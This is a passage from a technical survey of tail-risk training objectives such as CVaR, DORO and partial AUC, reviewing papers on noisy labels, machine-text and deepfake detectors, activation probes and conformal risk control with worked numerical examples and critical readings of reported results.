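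To test whether outliers were making the robust methods unstable, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became stable and performed well. When they then flipped 20% of the labels, ERM did only slightly worse, but the robust methods became much less accurate and unstable again. On the original data, DORO was more accurate and more stable than plain DRO. They also report improvements on two larger data sets, CelebA and CivilComments (a collection of online comments).

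The label-flipping result is clearer evidence than the removal experiment, which removed a fifth of the data based only on high loss. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed data may have been sound. Many people in COMPAS probably reoffended when their records suggested they wouldn't, or the reverse, and these cases have high loss despite correct labels.

DORO cannot distinguish the two either. Suppose 1% of the payments are a rare type of fraud, correctly labelled, with a loss of 5, while the 2% that are mislabelled have a loss of 3.9. With r = 2%, DORO discards half of the mislabelled payments and every rare fraud, the cases that tail training was supposed to protect. Because discarded examples contribute no gradient, their losses may stay high, in which case DORO will keep discarding them.

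In the ten-payment detector, the discarded loss of 2.10 comes from the only false alarm, so discarding it is correct only if that payment is mislabeled.

### What later work tried, 2025 and 2026

Better estimators can limit the damage from corrupt data but not remove it. Mulumudi and colleagues split the sample into blocks, cap extreme losses, evaluate the threshold form in each block and take the median. If a fraction r of the examples is corrupt and the losses have a finite variance, corruption adds an error of order √r/α. Ignoring constants, this is 2.8 when r = 2% and α = 5%. As before, the factor 1/α appears because the corrupt share of the tail can be r/α and the tail is more extreme than the rest. They say the method is feasible only for models with few parameters.

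Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that objectives like CVaR are a poor starting point because they may amplify outliers even when a method tries to allow for them. They cite DORO as one earlier attempt to handle outliers. In their version of DRO, the adversary moves examples by a limited average distance instead of giving large weights to a few of them. For linear models whose convex loss has a limited slope, they prove an error bound proportional to √r, even if an attacker who has seen the data replaces a fraction r of it with arbitrary examples. The method needs about d/r examples for d features, or 5,000 for 100 features and r = 2%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee does not cover CVaR objectives or deep networks.

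*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses the DRO objective by choosing, from the same kind of set of reweightings, the one with the lowest average loss. Examples with high losses therefore count less, on the grounds that their labels are more likely to be wrong. Tail training gives these examples more weight, so the two methods suit different kinds of data.

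*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a group of classifiers whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, and gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses in each batch. With 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, the method still did better on unfamiliar images than a version that gave the extra weight to random examples, and better than baselines without DRO. The proposed explanation is that mislabelled images have erratic losses during training, while under-represented ones have consistently high losses and so are selected more reliably. The comparison shows that selecting by loss helped, but it doesn't establish this explanation. A classifier that has learned the right answer would also give a mislabelled image a consistently high loss.

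If the data come in known groups, an analyst can sometimes separate noise from systematic error. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) does this for regression, with data from several environments, such as hospitals. The mean squared error in an environment is the square of the mean residual plus the variance of the residuals. Suppose one hospital has a mean residual of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean residual of 0 and a variance of 4. The second hospital has the larger mean squared error, 4 against 2, but the excess is noise that no model can remove. The method instead takes the CVaR of the squared mean residuals, so it puts the weight on the first hospital, where a better model could help.

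## Training for low false positive rates, 2022 to 2025

Someone who deploys a detector often knows in advance which part of the tail matters. Most of the inputs that it screens are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful and a detector catches 80 of them:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
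|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

To hold the false positive rate at a fraction α, the operator has to set the cut-off at the level that a fraction α of harmless inputs exceed. That level is the VaR of the harmless inputs' scores. Only the harmless inputs near or above it affect how many harmful ones the detector can catch, so the relevant tail consists of the highest-scoring negatives. ("Negatives" are harmless inputs and "positives" harmful ones.)

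### Partial AUC

One-way partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0 and α. Dividing it by α normalises it to the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative from the highest-scoring fraction α of negatives.

Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6. Of ten negatives, the top two score 0.8 and 0.5 and the other eight score 0.3. The positive scores higher in 19 of the 20 positive-negative pairs, so the full AUC is 0.95. The partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 20% counts only the top two negatives. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairs that include them, so the normalised partial AUC is 0.75.

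Two-way partial AUC also sets a minimum r for the true positive rate, the share of positives caught. It measures the area under the ROC curve in the region where the false positive rate is at most α and the true positive rate is at least r. Only the lowest-scoring fraction 1−r of positives affects this area, because the detector has already caught the others when its true positive rate reaches r. With r = 0.5 in the example, only the positive with score 0.6 counts. It scores higher than one of the top two negatives, so the normalised value is 0.5. A detector that never catches half the positives within the permitted false positive rate gets zero.

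### A CVaR for every positive

Like the error count, partial AUC has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so training needs a surrogate loss. The usual choice is a pairwise loss L that falls as the gap (the positive's score minus the negative's) grows, such as the squared hinge, max(1 − gap, 0)². The partial AUC loss is the average of L over all pairs of a positive and a negative from the highest-scoring fraction α of negatives.

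One earlier method, from the 2010s, selected those negatives by sorting the scores of the whole training set at every step, and it worked only for linear models. Another took the highest-scoring negatives in each minibatch, which gives a biased objective for the same reason as batch CVaR. *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how to avoid the sorting.

Their argument considers one positive at a time. With that positive's score fixed, a higher-scoring negative means a smaller gap and a larger loss. The top fraction α of negatives by score is therefore also the top fraction α by pairwise loss, and the average over them is the CVaR of that positive's losses. If Lᵢⱼ is the loss of positive i against negative j, and there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the threshold form turns the partial AUC loss into

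(1/n₊) · sum over i of min over τᵢ of [τᵢ + (1/(αn₋)) · sum over j of max(Lᵢⱼ − τᵢ, 0)].

In the example, with α = 0.2 and the squared hinge, the losses are:

| Positive | Against 0.8 | Against 0.5 | Against each 0.3 | CVaR | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.585 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.125 | 0.49 to 0.81 |

The partial AUC loss is the mean of the two CVaRs, 0.855. The two ranges for τ do not overlap, so each positive needs its own threshold. A single CVaR over all 20 pairs would be a different objective, because the four largest losses include the pair of 0.6 with 0.3, which does not count toward the partial AUC, and leave out the pair of 0.9 with 0.5.

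At α = 1/n₋, the loss includes only the highest-scoring negative, and the objective is known as the infinite push. At α = 1, the loss is the ordinary surrogate for AUC.

### Why the collapse theorem does not apply

The theorem that CVaR training cannot beat ERM under the 0/1 loss assumes a tail over all examples together. Here each positive has a separate tail of negatives. If L is 1 when the negative scores higher and 0 otherwise, the CVaR for a positive is min(1, e/α), where e is the share of negatives above it. The collapse therefore happens within each positive, but the average of these capped values is not a function of the average e, which is 1 minus the AUC. Two detectors with two positives and ten negatives show the difference:

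| | Negatives above one positive | Negatives above the other | AUC | Partial AUC, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Detector B | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training for AUC would select B, which detects no positives until it has raised two false alarms, whereas training for partial AUC would select A, which detects half the positives with no false alarms.

No partial AUC objective could improve on a fully flexible classifier trained on cross-entropy with unlimited data. Such a classifier would learn each input's true probability of being harmful, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by that probability gives the highest possible true positive rate at every false positive rate. A partial AUC objective can help only when the model is too simple, or the data too limited, to learn those probabilities.

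### The exact and the smooth algorithm

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm for the exact objective is called SOPA:

1. Set the threshold τᵢ of every positive to zero.
2. Draw a minibatch of positives and a minibatch of negatives, and compute the loss of every pair.
3. Give a pair a weight of 1 if its loss is above the positive's threshold and 0 if not.
4. Move each sampled positive's threshold against the slope 1 − (share of its losses above τᵢ)/α.
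5. Average the gradients of the weighted pair losses, divide by α, and take a step against the result.

The gradients are correct on average for any batch size, but the earlier difficulties with the threshold form remain. Each threshold is updated only when its positive is in the batch, which happens once in 125 steps on average with 4,000 positives and 32 in each batch. For a fixed model, the top negatives are also the same for every positive, so drawing more positives does not help if the batch lacks a top negative. At α = 0.001, a batch of 32 negatives contains no top negatives in 97% of steps, even when all the thresholds are correct.

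The smooth version replaces each CVaR with the KL-penalised average that has no cap on the weights. The loss for positive i becomes

ν · log(average over j of exp(Lᵢⱼ/ν)).

This objective has a gradient everywhere if the model and L do, but the penalty strength ν now does the work of α, and no value of ν reproduces the sharp cut of CVaR. For the positive with score 0.6, the weights on the negatives are:

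| | Negative at 0.8 | Negative at 0.5 | The eight at 0.3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| KL, ν = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| KL, ν = 1 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.669 |
| KL, ν = 10 | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.790 |

Zhu and colleagues tried these three values of ν in their experiments, so their search ranged from an objective that depends almost entirely on the worst negative to one close to the plain AUC. They also compared the values of the two objectives at 100 random settings of a network's parameters, and found that for a given α some ν brings them close together. As the table shows, the objectives can still have different weights when their values are similar.

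The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from a minibatch, as with tilted ERM. The smooth algorithm, SOPA-s, deals with this by keeping a running average uᵢ for each positive:

1. Draw the two minibatches and compute the pair losses.
2. For each sampled positive, replace uᵢ with (1−γ) times its old value plus γ times the batch average of exp(Lᵢⱼ/ν).
3. Give each pair the weight exp(Lᵢⱼ/ν)/uᵢ.
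4. Average the weighted gradients and take a step with momentum or with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter.

For two-way partial AUC, a third algorithm, SOTA-s, adds a second KL penalty of strength ν′ over the positives, so that low-scoring positives count more. It keeps the same uᵢ and adds one running average over all positives. When ν′ = ν, the two levels merge into a single log-sum-exp over all pairs. An exact version uses CVaR at both levels, but it puts one hinge inside another, which rules out unbiased minibatch gradients and makes the guaranteed convergence much slower. For a minimum true positive rate of r, the paper's formula for the exact version selects the lowest-scoring fraction r of positives, but the definition requires the lowest-scoring fraction 1−r.

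Zhu and colleagues prove that, after a number of steps proportional to 1/δ⁴, all three algorithms reach a point where the gradient, or a smoothed substitute for it, is at most δ on average. Halving δ therefore takes 16 times as many steps. For SOPA, they state that the number of steps also grows as 1/α. However, the last inequality of their proof contains a term in 1/α² multiplied by a constant that grows as 1/α, so the proof supports only a bound that grows as 1/α³. At α = 0.01, this raises the factor from 100 to a million, though such worst-case bounds have consistently been poor predictors of practical performance.

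### What Zhu and colleagues found

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Melanoma, a set of skin photographs in which 1.8% show the disease. For the two CIFAR sets, they made half the classes positive and deleted 80% of the positive images. Every network first trained on cross-entropy. They then reset its last layer and trained all layers on the objective under test. The table shows normalised one-way partial AUC on test data, up to a false positive rate of 30%:

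| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Full AUC, squared hinge | 0.866 | 0.747 | 0.782 |
| Top negatives in each batch | 0.869 | 0.749 | 0.768 |
| SOPA | 0.877 | 0.755 | 0.809 |
| SOPA-s | 0.869 | 0.747 | 0.778 |

SOPA did best on all three test sets. Much of its lead over cross-entropy comes from training on pairs. Full AUC training, which uses pairs without restricting them to the tail, achieves about two thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10 and two fifths on Melanoma. The smooth version of SOPA usually converged faster in training but did worse than the exact version on these test sets.

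The running average in SOPA-s, which the theory requires, made little difference on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in the main experiments, so each new batch almost replaced the old value. The partial AUC was 0.872 with γ = 1, which discards the old value entirely, and 0.873 with γ = 0.1.

For two-way partial AUC, with a false positive rate of at most 40% and a true positive rate of at least 60%, SOTA-s scored 0.580 on CIFAR-10 against 0.498 for cross-entropy, and 0.420 against 0.340 on Melanoma. The Melanoma result varied by 0.083 between runs, about as much as the gain. On molmuv, a data set of molecules, the score doubled from 0.161 to 0.327, but the standard deviation was 0.164 and only six of the 1,709 test molecules (0.35%) are positive. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe the gains on Melanoma and molmuv, the two most unbalanced data sets, as dramatic.

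These experiments all tested false positive rates too high for a large screening system. A limit of 30% leaves thousands of negatives in the tail, which makes training far easier than at 0.1%.

### A range that does not start at zero

An operator may also want to ignore the highest-scoring negatives, perhaps because some are mislabelled positives. Yao, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates*, handle any range of false positive rates, such as 5% to 50%. For the 5% to 50% range, the loss for each positive is the sum of the largest 50% of pairwise losses minus the sum of the largest 5%. DORO uses the same idea, discarding the worst losses before averaging the tail, but here it applies only to negatives.

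Subtracting one tail sum from another removes the convexity that CVaR has in the losses, and both sums have kinks. Yao and colleagues therefore smooth each sum as a function of the model's parameters, instead of smoothing the hinge or the example weights. Their tool is the Moreau envelope. For a function f, the envelope at w is the minimum over all v of

f(v) + ‖v − w‖²/(2μ).

For f(w) = |w|, the envelope equals w²/(2μ) when w is within μ of zero and |w| − μ/2 elsewhere, so a parabola replaces the kink. Its gradient is (w − v)/μ, where v is the minimising point. An algorithm can therefore compute the gradient by solving a small optimisation problem near w:

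1. Starting from the current w, look for nearby parameters v₅₀ that make the larger tail sum small. An inner loop of minibatch steps does this, with one threshold per positive, much as in SOPA.
2. Find v₅ in the same way for the smaller tail sum.
3. Move w in the direction v₅₀ − v₅, and repeat.

The inner loops must get longer as training proceeds. In the deep-network experiments, they grew from 50 steps in the first round to 5,000 in the tenth. The bound on the total number of steps grows as 1/δ⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the target δ multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 16 for a range of false positive rates that starts at zero.

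Yao and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with a separate detector for each of five conditions. The table gives the test partial AUC of a deep network between false positive rates of 5% and 50%:

| Condition | Cross-entropy | Full AUC | Top negatives in each batch | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.699 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
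| Fluid in the lungs | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Consolidation | 0.767 | 0.853 | 0.634 | 0.869 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.650 | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.752 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.788 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.851 |

The proposed method had the highest average in every comparison, but its lead over full AUC training ranged from 0.001 to 0.034, and results varied by 0.007 to 0.047 between runs of either method. The test set has 234 images, so fewer than 12 of them determine where the 5% limit falls. The batch method's failures on consolidation and collapsed tissue are more striking. Batches of 32 contain too few negatives to identify a range of ranks reliably.

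With linear models on fixed features, the method took 3 to 10 seconds of processor time to beat the training result that an older support vector method reached in about 90 seconds. The older method still scored 0.652 against 0.634 on the test images for collapsed lung tissue.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, applied the objective to detectors that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They did so because existing detectors do well on test sets but struggle in real use. Their data set has 639,483 texts from six domains: tweets, product reviews, scientific abstracts, news, student essays and fiction. Eleven language models wrote the machine-written texts, using prompts that each included one or more human examples to imitate. This makes the texts harder to detect than those in earlier collections, whose prompts mostly contained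 no examples.

Detectors with a high AUC can score much lower on two-way partial AUC. Thorat and Caines measured nine existing detectors on this metric, counting only false positive rates of at most 5% and true positive rates of at least 50%. On a scale of 0 to 100, Fakespot had an average AUC of 94.5 but a two-way score of 61.1, and Binoculars had 93.0 and 50.7. A detector trained on MAGE, an older collection, had an AUC of 78.9 and a two-way score of 3.6.

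They then trained five networks of different sizes on the new data, once with cross-entropy and once with the KL form of the two-way objective, which SOTA-s optimises. This is a tail objective but not CVaR. On test texts from the same sources, every network had an AUC above 99 with either loss. The two-way objective raised the two-way score of the largest network, DeBERTa-V3-large, by more than two points. It made almost no difference to two mid-sized networks and lowered the scores of the two smallest.

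The differences were larger on texts from other collections. The next table compares scores at a looser setting, with a false positive rate of at most 30% and a true positive rate of at least 40%. Thorat and Caines include their own test set in their reported average, so the last two columns average only the four outside collections.

| Network | Own test set, cross-entropy | Own test set, two-way | Other collections, cross-entropy | Other collections, two-way |
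|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-large | 96.2 | 98.6 | 21.1 | 30.3 |
| ModernBERT-base | 98.4 | 98.4 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| distilRoBERTa-base | 98.0 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| TinyBERT | 92.2 | 91.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| BERT-tiny | 92.0 | 91.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Four of the five networks did better on unfamiliar texts when trained with the two-way objective, and distilRoBERTa did worse. Most of the gain for the two largest networks comes from one collection of student essays, where DeBERTa's score rose from 59.6 to 88.9 and ModernBERT's from 27.3 to 49.6. On two of the other collections, no network scored above 8 with either objective.

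The training procedures also differed in more than the loss. The four smaller networks trained on the two-way objective after finishing their cross-entropy training, so their two-way versions had more training in total than their cross-entropy versions. The batches for the two-way training were half machine-written, although machine-written texts make up 18% of the training data. DeBERTa is a cleaner comparison because it trained on each loss separately, but its two-way version used the same balanced batches.

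A harder test used texts with a human-written opening, continued by a small language model that had been further trained on human writing from the same domain. On this test, the two-way objective helped DeBERTa and the two smallest networks but hurt the two mid-sized ones. No network averaged above 75 at the stricter setting.

### When the cut-off does not transfer

Thorat and Caines also simulated a deployment. They chose cut-offs on their own student essays and applied them to the outside essay collection. With cut-offs meant to give a false positive rate of 1%, the results were:

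| Detector | False positive rate on new essays | True positive rate on new essays |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, cross-entropy | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| DeBERTa, two-way objective | 3.0% | 89.0% |

The abstract presents this gap as evidence for the two-way objective, but the detectors use different networks, and DeBERTa is nearly three times the size of ModernBERT. The comparisons within one network support the narrower claim that the objective improved the ranking of these particular essays.

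Even the better detector had a false positive rate of 15.6% with a cut-off meant to give 5%. Thorat and Caines note that Vanderbilt University submitted about 75,000 essays to a commercial detector in 2022. At a rate of 15.6%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 11,700 of them. With their strictest cut-off, the rate fell to 0.66%, or about 500 essays, and the detector caught 84% of machine-written essays.

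Partial AUC training alone cannot prevent such failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves each pairwise loss unchanged but can push every harmless input over the cut-off. Two other methods deal directly with error rates at a cut-off.

### Smoothed error rates

In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train probes to detect untruthful or toxic text from a language model's internal activations. Each probe is a linear classifier on one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. Llama-2, for instance, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The probes in each layer vote on whether to flag a text.

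If pᵢ is the probability of undesirable text that a probe gives to text i, its training loss is

(average of pᵢ over desirable texts) + c · (average of 1 − pᵢ over undesirable texts).

These two averages are smooth stand-ins for the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and a larger c puts more emphasis on missed cases. Nguyen and colleagues call the loss risk-aware, but it has no term for tail risk. If one desirable text scores 0.98 and nine score zero, the smoothed false positive rate is 0.098, the same as if all ten scored 0.098. At a cut-off of 0.5, the actual false positive rate is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

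The slope of pᵢ with respect to the probe's raw output is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for a desirable text scored at 0.5 and about 0.01 for one scored at 0.99. The most confident false positives therefore have almost no influence on training, whereas under cross-entropy they have the most. This protects the probe against wrong labels but leaves its worst mistakes largely uncorrected. Nguyen and colleagues also choose the number of votes needed to flag a text by the false negative rate first, and use the false positive rate only to break ties.

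### A guarantee from held-out data

Conformal risk control sets the cut-off after training, on labelled examples that the model has not seen. To keep the expected false positive rate at or below 1%, the operator takes n held-out harmless inputs and picks the lowest cut-off at which

(number of false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01.

With 999 held-out inputs, this allows nine false alarms. With fewer than 99, no cut-off meets the condition, and the detector may flag nothing. The extra 1 in the numerator covers the case where the next input is a false alarm. The guarantee holds for any model, on average over the random choice of held-out inputs.

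A model trained without accounting for the later choice of cut-off may lose many true detections when that cut-off is applied. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) differentiates through the choice of cut-off during training, and extends the guarantee from the average loss to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The paper tests the method on tumour segmentation, in which a model marks the diseased part of an image, with the limit placed on missed tumour. Average performance was better than when the cut-off was set after training.

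The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Calibrating a detector on DACTYL's essays would not have guaranteed its false positive rate on the outside essay collection, where the rate tripled for one detector and exceeded 90% for the other.

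## Detectors trained on their worst cases, 2022 to 2026

The tail in partial AUC consists of the highest-scoring harmless inputs. Other work on detectors draws the tail from all training examples, groups of people, small changes to a single input, or the tokens of a single text. These objectives use nearly the same formula but protect different cases.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. In *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to train detectors that work about equally well for everyone. Earlier tests had found that detectors' error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between races.

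Their first method, DAG-FDD, minimises the CVaR of the cross-entropy over all training images and needs no information about race or gender. As the weight form showed, CVaR is at least the mean loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, because equal weights on the group's members do not exceed the cap.

A group whose share π is below α gets a weaker guarantee, which is that its mean loss is at most α/π times CVaR. Giving each of its members the full weight of 1/(αn) uses π/α of the total weight, and the other losses cannot be negative, so CVaR is at least π/α times the group's mean loss.

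Ju and colleagues used validation data to choose α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They chose 0.5 in most cases and never went below 0.3. Their main data set, FaceForensics++ (FF++), has about 76,000 training images. At α = 0.5, the bound covers women (56% of the images) and white people (75%), but not men. It also does not cover any of the eight combinations of race and gender for which they report results, so it does not explain any improvement in these smaller groups under this training. Black women, the smallest of the eight, make up 1.5% of the images, so their mean loss could be 34 times the CVaR.

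The algorithm uses binary search to find the best τ for each minibatch, so its objective is batch CVaR. With 640 images per batch and α = 0.5, the tail holds 320 images, so the downward bias is negligible. An α small enough to cover Black women would leave about nine images in the tail.

### Known groups, with a tail inside each

The second method, DAW-FDD, requires group labels and uses CVaR twice. For each group g, it first computes L_g, the CVaR of that group's losses at a tail fraction α_g. With K groups, it then minimises

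τ + (1/(αK)) · [max(L₁ − τ, 0) + … + max(L_K − τ, 0)]

over τ and the model's parameters. The outer tail counts every group equally, whatever its size. The inner tail addresses a different imbalance, between real and fake images. Judging by the reported error rates, about 82% of the FF++ test images are fake. If the easiest images in each group are mostly fakes, leaving them out gives the real ones more influence.

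For most networks the tuned values were α = 0.5 and α_g = 0.9. With eight groups, training minimises the average of the four worst group losses, each measured on the worst 90% of the group's images. An image in the worst 90% of one of those four groups counts about 19 times as much as under ERM if it shows a Black woman, and about 0.7 times as much if it shows a white woman, from the largest group.

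### What changed for the detectors

Ju and colleagues trained five networks on FF++. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest false positive rates among the eight groups at a cut-off of 0.5. AUC is on a scale of 0 to 100. The Xception figures are averages over five runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Network | AUC, ordinary loss | AUC, DAG-FDD | AUC, DAW-FDD | Gap, ordinary loss | Gap, DAG-FDD | Gap, DAW-FDD |
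|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 95.0 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 24.0 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| DSP-FWA | 91.8 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| RECCE | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 13.5 |

The gap shrank for every network, but AUC rose clearly only for Xception and EfficientNet-B3. Results varied a lot between runs. For Xception, the standard deviation of the gap was 9 points under ordinary training and 12 under DAG-FDD. DAG-FDD's 10-point reduction is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.9 for DAW-FDD's reduction.

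The tuning also favoured the new losses. For each of them, Ju and colleagues picked the setting with the smallest differences in false positive rates on validation data, provided AUC fell by no more than 5%. Ordinary training had no such setting to tune. If five runs differ only by chance, the best one beats their mean by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, so this selection could explain some of the single-run improvements.

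In the Xception run that the paper breaks down by group, DAG-FDD improved both the tail and the average. It lowered the false positive rate for all eight groups, and the highest rate fell from 36.7% to 14.3%. With DSP-FWA, the highest rate rose slightly, from 42.0% to 42.9%, but the gap still shrank because the group with the lowest rate did worse. The false positive rate for Black men doubled from 20.7% to 41.3%, or from 19 to 38 of 92 images.

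A gap can also shrink because the detector flags less. On Celeb-DF, a second data set, DAG-FDD cut the gap from 11.8 to 2.5 points, but the overall false positive rate fell from 13.0% to 2.4% and the share of deepfakes caught fell from 95.8% to 87.4%. Rates that are all near zero cannot differ much, so raising the ordinary detector's cut-off would have had some of the same effect. AUC also rose from 97.2 to 98.0, so the ranking improved a little. Choosing α by a measure that also counts missed deepfakes gave a better balance, with a gap of 7.0 points and 93.5% of deepfakes caught.

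The inner tail in DAW-FDD may add little. The fairness risk measure, a method from 2019, has the outer tail but not the inner one. In single runs, its gap was 10.4 points on Xception, against 6.6 for DAW-FDD, and 14.9 on RECCE, against 13.5. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A simpler alternative, cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, discards data that reweighting keeps. It reduced the AUC on Xception to 83.2 and widened the gap.

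When Ju and colleagues trained on FF++ and tested on the Deepfake Detection Challenge data, their methods no longer narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened it, from 17.2 points with the ordinary loss to 24.2 with DAG-FDD and 21.5 with DAW-FDD. Both methods did improve two other fairness measures, including the difference in AUC between groups, which fell from 33.8 points to 25.4 with DAG-FDD and 27.0 with DAW-FDD. All three detectors had an AUC between 56 and 60, not much better than guessing.

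### A re-test by other researchers

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, re-tested both losses as baselines for their own method. Their method, Face-Feature Tuning (FFT), leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small network to correct its scores, using a numerical description of the face as an extra input. This network learns from ordinary cross-entropy on held-out data. They had no reason to flatter the CVaR losses, which makes the results on OpenForensics, a large set of faces in everyday scenes, more convincing:

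| Training | Xception, accuracy | Xception, worst group | MobileNetV3, accuracy | MobileNetV3, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 94.87% | 92.92% | 92.88% | 91.66% |
| DAG-FDD | 97.07% | 95.16% | 95.86% | 94.35% |
| DAW-FDD | 96.80% | 94.94% | 96.33% | 93.90% |
| Ordinary loss, then FFT | 95.64% | 94.13% | 95.81% | 93.95% |

The groups are 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity, assigned by a separate classifier. Both CVaR losses left every group at least as accurate as before, but the worst group gained no more than the average. On Xception, DAG-FDD raised both worst-group and average accuracy by 2.2 points, which suggests that it improved the detector generally rather than sacrificing average accuracy to help the worst group. Group labels did not help the worst group either, since DAG-FDD, which does not use them, had higher worst-group accuracy than DAW-FDD with both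 networks.

It is also unclear how much of this improvement comes from the tail objective. Two other fairness methods that retrain the detector but are not built around CVaR raised Xception's accuracy by 1.1 and 1.6 points. FFT achieved 54% of DAG-FDD's gain for the worst group on Xception and 85% on MobileNetV3, without a tail objective but with extra data. Brown and Russell took the settings for the competing methods from the original papers and did not report variation between runs.

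Their second test held out one deepfake method, Face2Face, and trained the detectors on the others. Every detector then performed close to chance. On Xception, DAG-FDD raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.64 but lowered the accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 25%. On MobileNetV3, it seemed to make the detector much fairer, cutting the sum of the gaps in false and true positive rates from 1.07 to 0.22, but the AUC was 0.51. Brown and Russell warn that a detector that no longer separates real from fake treats all groups alike for that reason alone.

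### A tail that holds nine tenths of the data

Krubha, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-Generated Face Detection with Imbalanced Data*, combine CVaR with a loss for the full AUC. A frozen image model called CLIP turns each face into 768 numbers, and a three-layer network classifies them. The objective is

CVaR of the per-example losses + γ · (average pairwise loss over all real–fake pairs).

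The per-example loss is a form of cross-entropy that rescales and shifts the scores differently for each class to account for the imbalance between the 219,470 fake images and 42,690 real ones in the training set. Training also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters where a small change does not raise the loss much.

The best value of α, tuned between 0.1 and 1, was 0.9. At that value, the objective drops the easiest tenth of the examples and multiplies the weight of the rest by 1.11. The easiest examples have almost no gradient under cross-entropy, so this is nearly the same as training on the mean loss.

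One comparison comes close to isolating the CVaR term. Replacing the CVaR part with plain cross-entropy, with γ kept at 0.9, lowered the AUC from 0.969 to 0.965 and accuracy from 91.4% to 90.1%, a difference of 38 images out of 3,072. The replacement also removed the class-specific scaling, so either change could account for the drop. The drop is also smaller than the inconsistencies within the paper. A separate table gives the full method an AUC of 0.955 at the same γ, lower than the cross-entropy version's 0.965. All the results come from one random seed.

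Krubha and colleagues did not tune the cross-entropy version separately, and every measure they report is an average over the test set. The experiment therefore does not show whether performance improved on the hardest images.

### Random changes to one input

Adversarial training trains a classifier on the worst small change to each image within some limit, which protects against deliberate attacks but lowers accuracy on unchanged images. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require only that the classifier be right under all but a fraction α of random changes.

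For a single image, the loss exceeded by only a fraction α of the changes is a VaR. Robey and colleagues replace it with CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. If δ is a random change and ℓᵢ(w, δ) is the loss on image i after that change, the objective is the average over all images of

min over τᵢ of [τᵢ + (1/α) · (average over δ of max(ℓᵢ(w, δ) − τᵢ, 0))].

Each image has its own threshold, just as each positive did in partial AUC training. At α = 1, the method is ordinary training on randomly altered images. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches adversarial training. The algorithm repeats these steps:

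1. Draw a minibatch of images.
2. Draw several random changes and compute the loss of every image under each of them.
3. Move each image's threshold τᵢ against the slope 1 − (share of its losses at or above τᵢ)/α. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Average the gradients of the losses above their thresholds, divide by α, and take a step against the result.

The algorithm can draw any number of changes to an image, so the tail for one image can't run out of data the way a tail of training examples can. The batches must still be large enough to include tail changes. With α = 0.01, 82% of sets of 20 changes to an image contain no tail change.

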